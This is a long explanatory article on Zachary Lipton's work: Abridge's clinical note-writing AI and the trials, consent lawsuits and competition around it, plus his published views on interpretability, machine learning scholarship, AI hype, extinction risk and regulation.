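The software puts two noteworthy utterances in the same group if only a few others separate them, and it merges groups that are close enough. Suppose the limit is two, and it has picked utterances 10, 12, 13 and 40 for the medications subsection. The first three form one group and the last stands alone, so the subsection gets two sentences. This works because people tend to finish a topic before moving on. In the human notes, 82% of groups with more than one utterance consisted of consecutive utterances.

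Even a note chosen at random from the training data, about a different patient, scores 35, because all SOAP notes share a vocabulary. About two of the eight points between the top and bottom rows come from using T5, a newer language model that needed too much memory to process whole conversations.

Human ratings are more informative. Annotators reviewed notes for 45 visits and marked every sentence that an editor would have to delete because it was false, repetitive or incoherent. They kept 62% of Conv2Note's sentences and 75% of Cluster2Sent's. Cluster2Sent also produced longer notes, so it had roughly 21 usable sentences per visit, compared with 13 for Conv2Note. But its average score for comprehensiveness was only 2.76 out of 5. The annotators were not doctors, and they had helped write the reference notes.

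Some of the errors were invented details. When the software wrongly assigned a remark about a fractured leg to the immunisations subsection, one model wrote that the patient had once had a flu shot, because that is what such subsections usually contain. Another note, whose sentences were written separately, both confirmed and denied chest pain without distinguishing between the patient's current symptoms and those before a past fall. Krishna and colleagues said that a clinician must check the drafts.

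### How the product works

Abridge has since replaced these models, but its software still follows the same general plan. A clinician starts a recording on a phone, often through Epic's mobile app, and stops it when the patient leaves.

#### Speech recognition

The software first turns the audio into a transcript that identifies the speakers. General speech models transcribe drug names poorly because the names are unusual and new ones keep appearing. Lipton told Amplify Partners that Whisper, a well-known model, transcribes Ozempic as "Olympic".

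Oberst, Liang and Lipton, in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an Abridge white paper, measure the result with the standard word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Four mistakes in a 24-word passage give an error rate of 16.7%. On one of the company's own test sets, Abridge's error rate was 12.7%, against 16.6% for Google's medical speech model. But Google captured almost as many of the medical terms, which matter more, at 96.4% to Abridge's 97.0%. Abridge reports a much larger advantage on new drug names, with 83% fewer errors than Google.

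#### Drafting and linking

Other models write the note from the transcript and relevant information in the patient's record. Rao told Polevikov and Koshykov that in-house models do roughly 70% to 80% of Abridge's work and large general-purpose models from other companies do the rest.

When a clinician highlights part of the draft, a feature called Linked Evidence shows the matching part of the transcript and lets the clinician play the audio. Krishna and colleagues had proposed this use for their supporting utterances. The link is exact in Cluster2Sent because the software writes each sentence from a known group of utterances. The white papers do not explain how the current product finds its matches.

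#### Checking for unsupported statements

Before the clinician sees the draft, another model checks its claims against the conversation. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes the method. Lipton wrote the paper with Davis Liang, Michael Oberst and Chenhao Tan in August 2025, according to Abridge's *Pioneering the Gold Standard for AI in Healthcare*.

The model labels each claim as directly supported, a reasonable inference, a questionable inference, unmentioned, or contradicted. If a doctor discusses continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar, "diabetes" is a reasonable inference even if nobody says the word. The invented flu shot would count as unmentioned. Abridge separately grades how much harm an error could do. A slightly wrong dose is among the most serious errors because it affects treatment and is easy to overlook.

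A correction system then rewrites the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. In the paper's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it.

Abridge says its detector catches 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company advertises this as missing six times fewer errors (3% against 18%). But GPT-4o was already more than a year old, and Abridge had trained its detector specifically for this task. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which makes the catch rate hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged every sentence would catch 100% of unsupported claims. It also doesn't report how many unsupported claims remain in finished notes, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

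Checking what the note contains also cannot reveal what it leaves out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences from an ambient documentation system, not identified as Abridge's. In that review, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations (3.45% versus 1.47%).

#### The clinician's review

The clinician edits the draft and approves it before it enters the record. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), a study of Abridge at the University of California, Irvine, compares drafts with final notes to see how clinicians replace patients' everyday words with medical ones. Such edits also help Abridge improve its models.

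This last check may be weaker than it sounds. Ayyagari and Sundar say clinicians typically spend about 20 seconds editing. That may be enough time to fix a visible mistake, but not to compare a full note with a ten-minute conversation. A clinician who trusts the software is especially likely to miss an omission.

#### Testing a new version

Lipton told Amplify Partners that free text is hard to evaluate because several answers can be right. So before releasing a new version, Abridge shows clinicians notes from the old and new systems side by side without saying which is which. It uses a statistical test that lets staff check the results repeatedly and stop early. With an ordinary test, repeated checking raises the chance of mistaking luck for an improvement.

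A small group of trained users then tries the new version before everyone else gets it. Abridge tracks their edits and star ratings, which averaged 4.3 out of 5 for English-language visits over one three-month period. This careful process mostly shows whether a new version is better than the last one. Outside trials are needed to determine whether the product helps doctors at all.

### What outside trials found

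The best evidence so far is a randomized trial of Abridge that University of Wisconsin researchers published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The university's hospitals and the US National Institutes of Health funded it, and Abridge contributed no money. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how the team randomly divided 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants into three groups that started using the software at different times. Over 24 weeks, the team could compare clinicians who already had it with those still waiting.

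Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, from an average of about 2.5. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.04, and the team had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 because it was testing two main outcomes.

The software saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on such tools. When Afshar and Baumann removed a few extreme values, the saving fell to 20 minutes. After a similar correction, the reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant. Ayyagari and Sundar, by contrast, write that Abridge saved clinicians an average of two hours a day in 2023.

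The burnout result is impressive given how little time the software saved. In interviews, clinicians said they felt less stressed and could pay more attention to patients, which may explain it. But some of the improvement may reflect their expectations, because they knew when they had the software, rated their own burnout, and could enrol only if they were willing to try it.

The same review describes less favourable results from a pilot at one emergency department, which compared Abridge with human scribes over 710 visits. Doctors spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's notes with Abridge, against 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, and Abridge's notes on children were of lower quality. The two studies are compatible because most of the Wisconsin clinicians had no human scribe, and software can save time for a doctor who types every note while still being worse than a trained assistant.

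A larger study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), also linked Abridge to lower burnout. It covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, according to Yale Daily News' *AI notetakers reduce doctor burnout, Yale study finds* (2025). The study is weaker support for the company because it lists Abridge among its authors' employers.

These results also go out of date quickly. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can change its software without notice, so a hospital may not have the same tool in week 15 as in week 2. Rao has suggested that AI products carry a "fresh until" date, like a milk carton.

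### Lawsuits over consent

Only 22 patients in the Wisconsin trial refused to be recorded, and 99.92% agreed. Several lawsuits now claim that other hospitals never properly asked.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, in November 2025. He says he learned from his medical notes that a clinic had used Abridge to record his July appointment. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the complaint estimates that more than 100,000 patients were affected. The complaint also alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to charts saying that patients had been told about the recording and "consented". If that is true, the software added the kind of unsupported statement that Abridge says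 it works to eliminate.

Sharp said safety and privacy were its top priorities but declined to discuss pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. The suit cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A May review by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still lists the case among current class actions, and no ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since.

In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court over similar claims, TechTarget reported. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law that appears to involve Abridge and Allegheny Health Network.

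A suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio also challenges the later use of recordings. A parent claims that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products without proper consent, according to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

In their paper on SOAP notes, Krishna, Lipton and their colleagues expected no additional privacy risks, because a hospital could discard each conversation once the software had written the note. A company selling such software has reasons to keep the conversation longer, because clinicians need the transcript to check a draft and the company can use data from real visits to improve its models. According to Saucedo's complaint, Sharp told him that his recording could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

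### Epic's rival product and the handover

Abridge's growth has depended heavily on Epic, which supplies electronic health records software to about 42% of US hospitals. In February 2024, Abridge launched a version that clinicians could use inside Epic's software. In August 2025, Epic announced its own note-writing tool, built with Microsoft. STAT's *Abridge CEO downplays impact of Epic’s new AI on call with customers* (2025) reports that Rao held a meeting to reassure hospital customers. Epic released the tool, called AI Charting, on 4 February 2026, according to Sacra's *Abridge constrained by Epic partnership*.

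Lipton discussed the threat that month with the STAT reporter Brittany Trang. *Abridge CTO on Epic and what's after AI scribing* (Aguilar, 2026) summarises the interview, in which Lipton also described expanding into billing codes, insurance approvals and clinical decision support. On the Bloomberg Intelligence podcast, he argued for a single platform that guides documentation, billing and care decisions during the visit.

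Rao gave Polevikov and Koshykov the example of a doctor ordering a sleep study, which normally means waiting weeks for the insurer's approval. Abridge's software looks up the patient's plan during the visit and shows the doctor which two questions still need an answer, so that approval can come immediately.

This is a sensible response to a competitor that could include note-writing in a package hospitals already buy, but it makes Abridge's task harder. Rao says the company deliberately started with clerical work, where mistakes are less dangerous than in advice on care. The Wisconsin trial tested note-writing, so it provides little evidence that such advice would be safe or useful.

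Lipton did not run Abridge's technology for long after that. On 21 May 2026, the company announced his successor, San Oo, who had held senior engineering roles at Notion and Slack. The announcement did not mention Lipton. When he became chief scientific officer in 2023, Abridge had raised $27 million and served a little over 2,000 clinicians. At the handover, it operated in more than 270 health systems, expected to support over 100 million conversations that year, and was valued at $5.3 billion, according to Healthcare Dive.

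The company has since announced a healthcare model with Nvidia and an investment from the drug maker Eli Lilly, according to Healthcare Brew. Neither Abridge nor Lipton appears to have said publicly what his advisory work involves.

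## His public views on AI hype, AI risk and regulation, 2016 to 2026

Lipton began criticising his own field in print while he was still a doctoral student. Researchers were proposing hard-to-follow models for hospitals, courts and banks, and many of them said such models ought to be "interpretable". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what these researchers meant by the term.

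### What makes a model interpretable

Researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton thought that either everyone agreed on an unwritten definition, or there was no definition and the claims only sounded scientific. After reading the literature, he concluded the latter.

He then looked at why people want interpretability. Researchers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers. If someone also wants an interpretation, the score must leave out something they care about. Lipton found five aims that such scores leave out.

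| Aim | What people hope for | Lipton's example or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence in relying on the model | If trust only means expecting accurate predictions, a good enough score should provide it |
| Causality | Clues about what causes what | Two things may go together because a hidden factor causes both |
| Transferability | Good results in new conditions | Borrowers can improve a credit score by asking for higher limits, without becoming any better at repaying |
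| Informativeness | Help for a person who has to decide | A PhD student learns little from an adviser who just names a conference |
| Fair and ethical decisions | A way to detect discrimination and contest a decision | An explanation helps with an appeal only if someone can test its claims |

In one of his examples, taken from earlier research on pneumonia, a model predicted that patients who also had asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction correct.

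Lipton thought people should distinguish between two ways of pursuing these aims. One is to use a transparent model, whose workings a person can follow. The other is to explain an opaque model's answers afterwards, which he called post-hoc interpretation.

Transparency has at least three meanings: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (simulatability), each input and parameter makes sense by itself (decomposability), or researchers can prove that training will settle on a single solution (algorithmic transparency). A linear model with many thousands of inputs has the third property but not the first, though people often assume linear models have all three. A person might be able to work through a small neural network.

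Even a single weight in a model can mislead. Lipton mentions that flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on what else the model includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vaccine halves the risk, from 4% to 2% in young people and from 20% to 10% in old people. If 200 of 1,000 young people and 800 of 1,000 old people are vaccinated, 8.4% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader who found that weight easy to understand would wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises the risk of flu.

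Post-hoc methods include written explanations, similar past cases and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image where a change would most affect the answer. They let people keep an accurate but opaque model. But changing one pixel may produce a very different map, and a program that learns to imitate human explanations may produce plausible ones that have little to do with the decision. Lipton noted that people also give plausible explanations that hide how they decided. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination.

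Lipton asked researchers to say which kind of interpretability they meant and to show that their model had it. He also warned that insisting on transparency to win doctors' trust could hold back better care if an opaque model predicted more accurately.

Other researchers adopted his division. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a review of the field, uses it but also describes authors who call a model "interpretable" only if people can understand its internal workings. On that view, a system can justify its answers without being interpretable. This narrower usage has an advantage because it keeps people from mistaking a persuasive explanation for an understanding of the model.

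Lipton's view seems to have hardened. He later told *Fortune* that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense", according to press quotations on his Carnegie Mellon University profile. He said radiologists had asked him for help because their hospitals had installed systems whose explanations of medical images made no sense or did not address what they wanted to know.

### Four faults in research papers

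Two years after the interpretability paper, Lipton extended his criticism to the way his field wrote up its research. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), he and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, described four common faults. They wrote the paper for a workshop on debates in machine learning, and took their examples from their own work and that of established researchers to avoid embarrassing students who could not easily reply.

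They objected first to authors presenting speculation as explanation. One example is batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the signals passing between a network's layers. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals during training. They never specified how to measure the change, and later work suggested the explanation might be wrong. By then other researchers were repeating it as well-known fact.

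Authors also often failed to identify what had improved their results. Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of advances that researchers had credited to elaborate new network designs, and found that the gains came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, the ordinary LSTM, the 1997 design that Lipton had used for diagnosis, performed best. The usual remedy is an ablation study, which involves removing one component at a time to see whether the results get worse.

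The third fault, "mathiness", a term taken from the economist Paul Romer, means mixing words and equations so loosely that each hides weaknesses in the other. The inventors of Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's weights, showed that it worked well in practice. They also included a theorem, but it covered a simpler class of problems than neural networks pose, and another researcher later found an error in the proof. Lipton recalled that early in his PhD an experienced colleague told him to put more equations in a paper. The colleague did not approve of the custom but knew that it impressed reviewers.

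Finally, Lipton and Steinhardt criticised misleading language, such as the claim that a program classified skin cancer at "dermatologist level". The program did well on test images drawn from the same source as its training images, whereas a dermatologist must diagnose any case a patient brings in. They also listed "fear" among the terms that suggest human qualities without justification, though Lipton himself had used it for a method that helps programs avoid catastrophic mistakes.

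#### The case for untidy papers

They expected to hear that nobody should interfere with a field that was doing so well, and they answered that careful experiments had produced much of its success. Readers of their drafts raised a harder objection, based on how networks learn. A program can adjust its weights after checking every training example or after checking only a small random sample. Using a sample makes each step less accurate but usually produces a good result sooner. The readers suggested that a field that publishes many rough papers might likewise progress faster than one that publishes a few clean ones.

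The best evidence for this is the 2012 image recognition paper that helped start the deep learning boom. It combined several techniques without an ablation study, and some of them later turned out to be unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that the experiments were so expensive, and the results so important, that waiting for such a study might have done the field more harm than good. They also concede that strict standards can delay unusual ideas, as in economics, where a paper may take years to publish.

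They replied that most improvements need only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should ignore the advice when it would stop them from sharing an idea. This is convincing for small studies but less so for the largest models, where repeating one training run with one component removed may cost more than a university laboratory can afford.

Published responses seem to have been mostly sympathetic. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises the four criticisms with evident approval. The statistician Andrew Gelman drew attention to the paper on his blog in 2019 and discussed hype and papers that resemble advertisements, according to the bibliography of *pAI/MSc* (2026), a paper on machine learning research with human oversight. The problem of language persists. In April 2026 Gelman's blog published *In ML, everyone’s Humpty Dumpty* (2026),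 whose author would find machine learning papers easier to read if they kept to the established meanings of terms.

### A blog about uncertainty

Lipton wanted to reach people who do not read research papers, and he had started Approximately Correct partly for that reason. He told Compass Datacenters in 2021 that the name has three meanings. One comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical account of what a program can learn from a limited sample. A typical guarantee has this form:

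P(error of the learned model ≤ error of the best available model + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the learned model's error rate is within two percentage points of the best one's. More data allows smaller values of ε and δ.

The name also describes machine learning in practice, where a system may solve slightly the wrong problem but still be useful because it works at a large scale. The third meaning refers to science writing. Lipton was annoyed that people who explained research to the public were seldom honest about what was still unknown.

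He used the blog to announce a series on what he called an "AI Misinformation Epidemic". He accepted that AI deserved much of the attention it was getting, because programs had become much better at recognising images and speech. A blogger who quoted the announcement in *Link* agreed that the subject mattered but found it "surprisingly lame" to announce a plan to write when only an outline existed.

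In February 2019, OpenAI declined to release the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and newspapers ran alarming headlines. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said the company was worried about how people might use large language models to generate text. A post on Lipton's blog, which Zeus News reproduced, called GPT-2 a "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent language model". The post also questioned whether OpenAI was right to withhold the code and data, and why this was news at all.

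Clark's reason does not depend on GPT-2 being a scientific breakthrough, since a modest improvement can still make misuse easier. Lipton was right in his post that the headlines exaggerated what the program could do, but he gave readers little warning of how capable a series of slightly bigger models would become. Less than four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a newer model from the same family.

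#### "Marketing fluff"

Lipton thought companies were adding to the confusion by renaming what they did. On the Compass Datacenters podcast, he described firms that had called themselves big data companies, then analytics companies, then machine learning companies. He compared them to physicists who have a breakthrough, become popular and announce that they now do "schmysics".

In Lipton's account, the name "machine learning" marked a real change of method. The founders of AI had mostly tried to build intelligence out of logic and explicit rules, while the researchers who later adopted the new name preferred statistics. They chose it partly because AI had a reputation for promising too much. He dismissed the return to "AI" in the 2010s as "marketing fluff" because companies were still fitting models to data.

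A historical comparison in Communications of the ACM supports the outline of his account. It contrasts an older, government-funded AI built on hand-written rules with a newer kind that learns from data and depends on investors. *Please don't say 'It used to be called big data'* (2016), which predates his remark, instead emphasizes the technical change behind the new label. It treats deep learning as a specific class of methods with much better results than before. Lipton would presumably agree about deep learning, and his objection to "AI" is mostly fair, but he has also used fashionable terms himself. In 2018 he complained that researchers were stretching the term "generative model", and in 2023 he told senators that Abridge sold "Generative AI solutions".

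In the same interview he argued that ethical problems arise from decisions, not from algorithms considered in isolation. Nobody minds how a program predicts which cereal a person will eat, but a program that advises a judge on whether to release a defendant raises ethical concerns, especially if it learned from arrest data. If police watch one group more closely, its members are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and the program will overestimate their risk. He made a similar point when he told CBC News that "not every problem is a prediction problem."

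### Jobs and extinction

By 2023, public debate had moved on to AI's possible effects on work and human survival. That spring, Lipton told *The New York Times* that AI would affect "tasks that are more repetitive, more formulaic, more generic". This was a sensible forecast for the chatbots of the time, but it now looks too narrow. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires original proofs rather than repetitive or formulaic work.

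In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who signed a statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, said the signatories had kept it short and left out detailed remedies to avoid diluting the message, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

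Lipton does not appear to have published a full argument for or against that view. The closest he came was a criticism in his 2018 paper with Steinhardt. In *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the danger, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers this relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI starts contributing to its own improvement, the effort grows with its intelligence, and progress could become very fast. Bostrom had assumed that intelligence and optimisation power could each be measured by a single number. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that both are "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that pack several meanings together.

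This is a good criticism of the equation, but it does little to weaken the concern behind it. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern can drop the general measure and talk only about skill at AI research. A system skilled enough at it could speed up its own development while remaining poor at many other things. Lipton and Steinhardt did not address this version because their subject was careless language.

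### Advice to the Senate

Lipton set out his views on regulation most fully in November 2023, when senators invited him to a forum on privacy and liability. He wrote *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation* (Lipton, 2023) in a personal capacity but listed both his university post and his position as chief scientific officer of Abridge. The Abridge position gave him a financial interest in how Congress treated medical AI.

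His main advice was to write rules for particular uses of AI. He compared general calls for safe and trustworthy AI to a law telling people to "be good". A medical program and a hiring program can harm different people in different ways, so broad rules would be either empty or wasteful.

He also asked lawmakers not to tie rules to technical details that might soon change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined certain powerful models partly by size, as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Lipton pointed out that a model with a tenth as many might soon perform equally well. The definition also required dangerous abilities, which he didn't mention, but a small model with those abilities would still have fallen outside it. However, officials can count parameters far more easily than they can measure danger.

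He was equally wary of requiring explanations or red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He wrote that popular explanation methods often contradict one another and had failed most tests of whether they help people. He approved of red teaming but called it "more a 'vibe' than a concrete practice", because nobody had settled what it includes. He proposed specifying the results a system must achieve instead.

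#### Who pays for a mistake

Lipton argued that liability rules should depend on how much control the human keeps, though he left the exact rules open. He held that if a medical chatbot diagnoses a patient and orders treatment with no doctor involved, its developers and the organisation deploying it should bear all the liability. If the chatbot only suggests possible diagnoses and a doctor makes the decision, he found the case hard to distinguish from a doctor using Google, and courts seldom hold Google responsible for malpractice.

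The principle is reasonable, but it also suits Abridge, whose notes need a clinician's approval. It assumes that the clinician checks the work, and a person who approves a draft in a hurry may have less control than the law presumes. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project raised a broader concern at the same event, warning that AI could lead courts to penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation (Arnold, 2023, *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

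#### Old and new threats to privacy

Lipton told the senators that his biggest privacy worries at Abridge were ordinary ones, such as secure storage and control over who can see patient data. AI adds the risk that a model memorises a patient's details and repeats them to someone else. This is more likely when developers train for a long time on a small dataset, because they reuse each record more often. He recommended testing how often it happens and removing identifying details before training. He thought new rules should concentrate on these added risks and leave the familiar ones to existing law.

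Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw the existing law as the problem. He told the forum that the most important step Congress could take was to pass privacy legislation, ideally a comprehensive law (*Statement of Samir Jain*, 2023). The later lawsuits over Abridge's recordings support parts of both positions. They mostly concern consent and the use of data, which are old issues, as Lipton said. But hospitals are recording many more conversations because AI can now turn them into notes, and this can make an old gap in the law much more important.

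### OpenAI's board and "smart" machines

Ten days after the date on Lipton's Senate statement, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, apparently had no warning. Lipton told CNBC, whose report also appears as Newsio's *OpenAI shakeup has rocked Silicon Valley* (2023), that Microsoft might want a seat on the board before it next put $15 billion into a startup. He expected investors to stay enthusiastic because the dispute was about the company and its ideology, with "not even a whiff of diminished promise" in the technology.

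The first remark is a joke with a serious point about investors who lack control. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had the opposite fear. A nonprofit board governed OpenAI, and the company's backers were trying to reverse the board's decision. According to Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, Marcus wrote that the prospect made him feel sick to his stomach. If the board existed to restrain commercial pressure, giving the largest investor a seat would have weakened it. Lipton does not seem to have addressed that problem publicly.

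In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, which, like Bostrom's equation, treats intelligence as a single scale. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), Lipton said that the models had "remarkably broad capabilities" but that the word "smart" was "a bit too human" for them. He said a calculator is much "smarter" than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics.

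Others in the article were more willing to make the comparison. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at the US National Science Foundation, said the best software already matched or exceeded people on many objective tests. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording proposed a stricter standard, that an AI should outperform humans on completely new problems. Researchers have since questioned whether existing tests can settle the matter. In Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, Koyejo says the field still lacks a science of AI measurement.

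Higher mathematics, which Lipton had used to show the limits of a calculator, is now one of AI's strongest subjects. His objection to the word "smart" still holds up better than one might expect, because it rested on the unevenness of machines' abilities and he had set no limit on how far they could grow.
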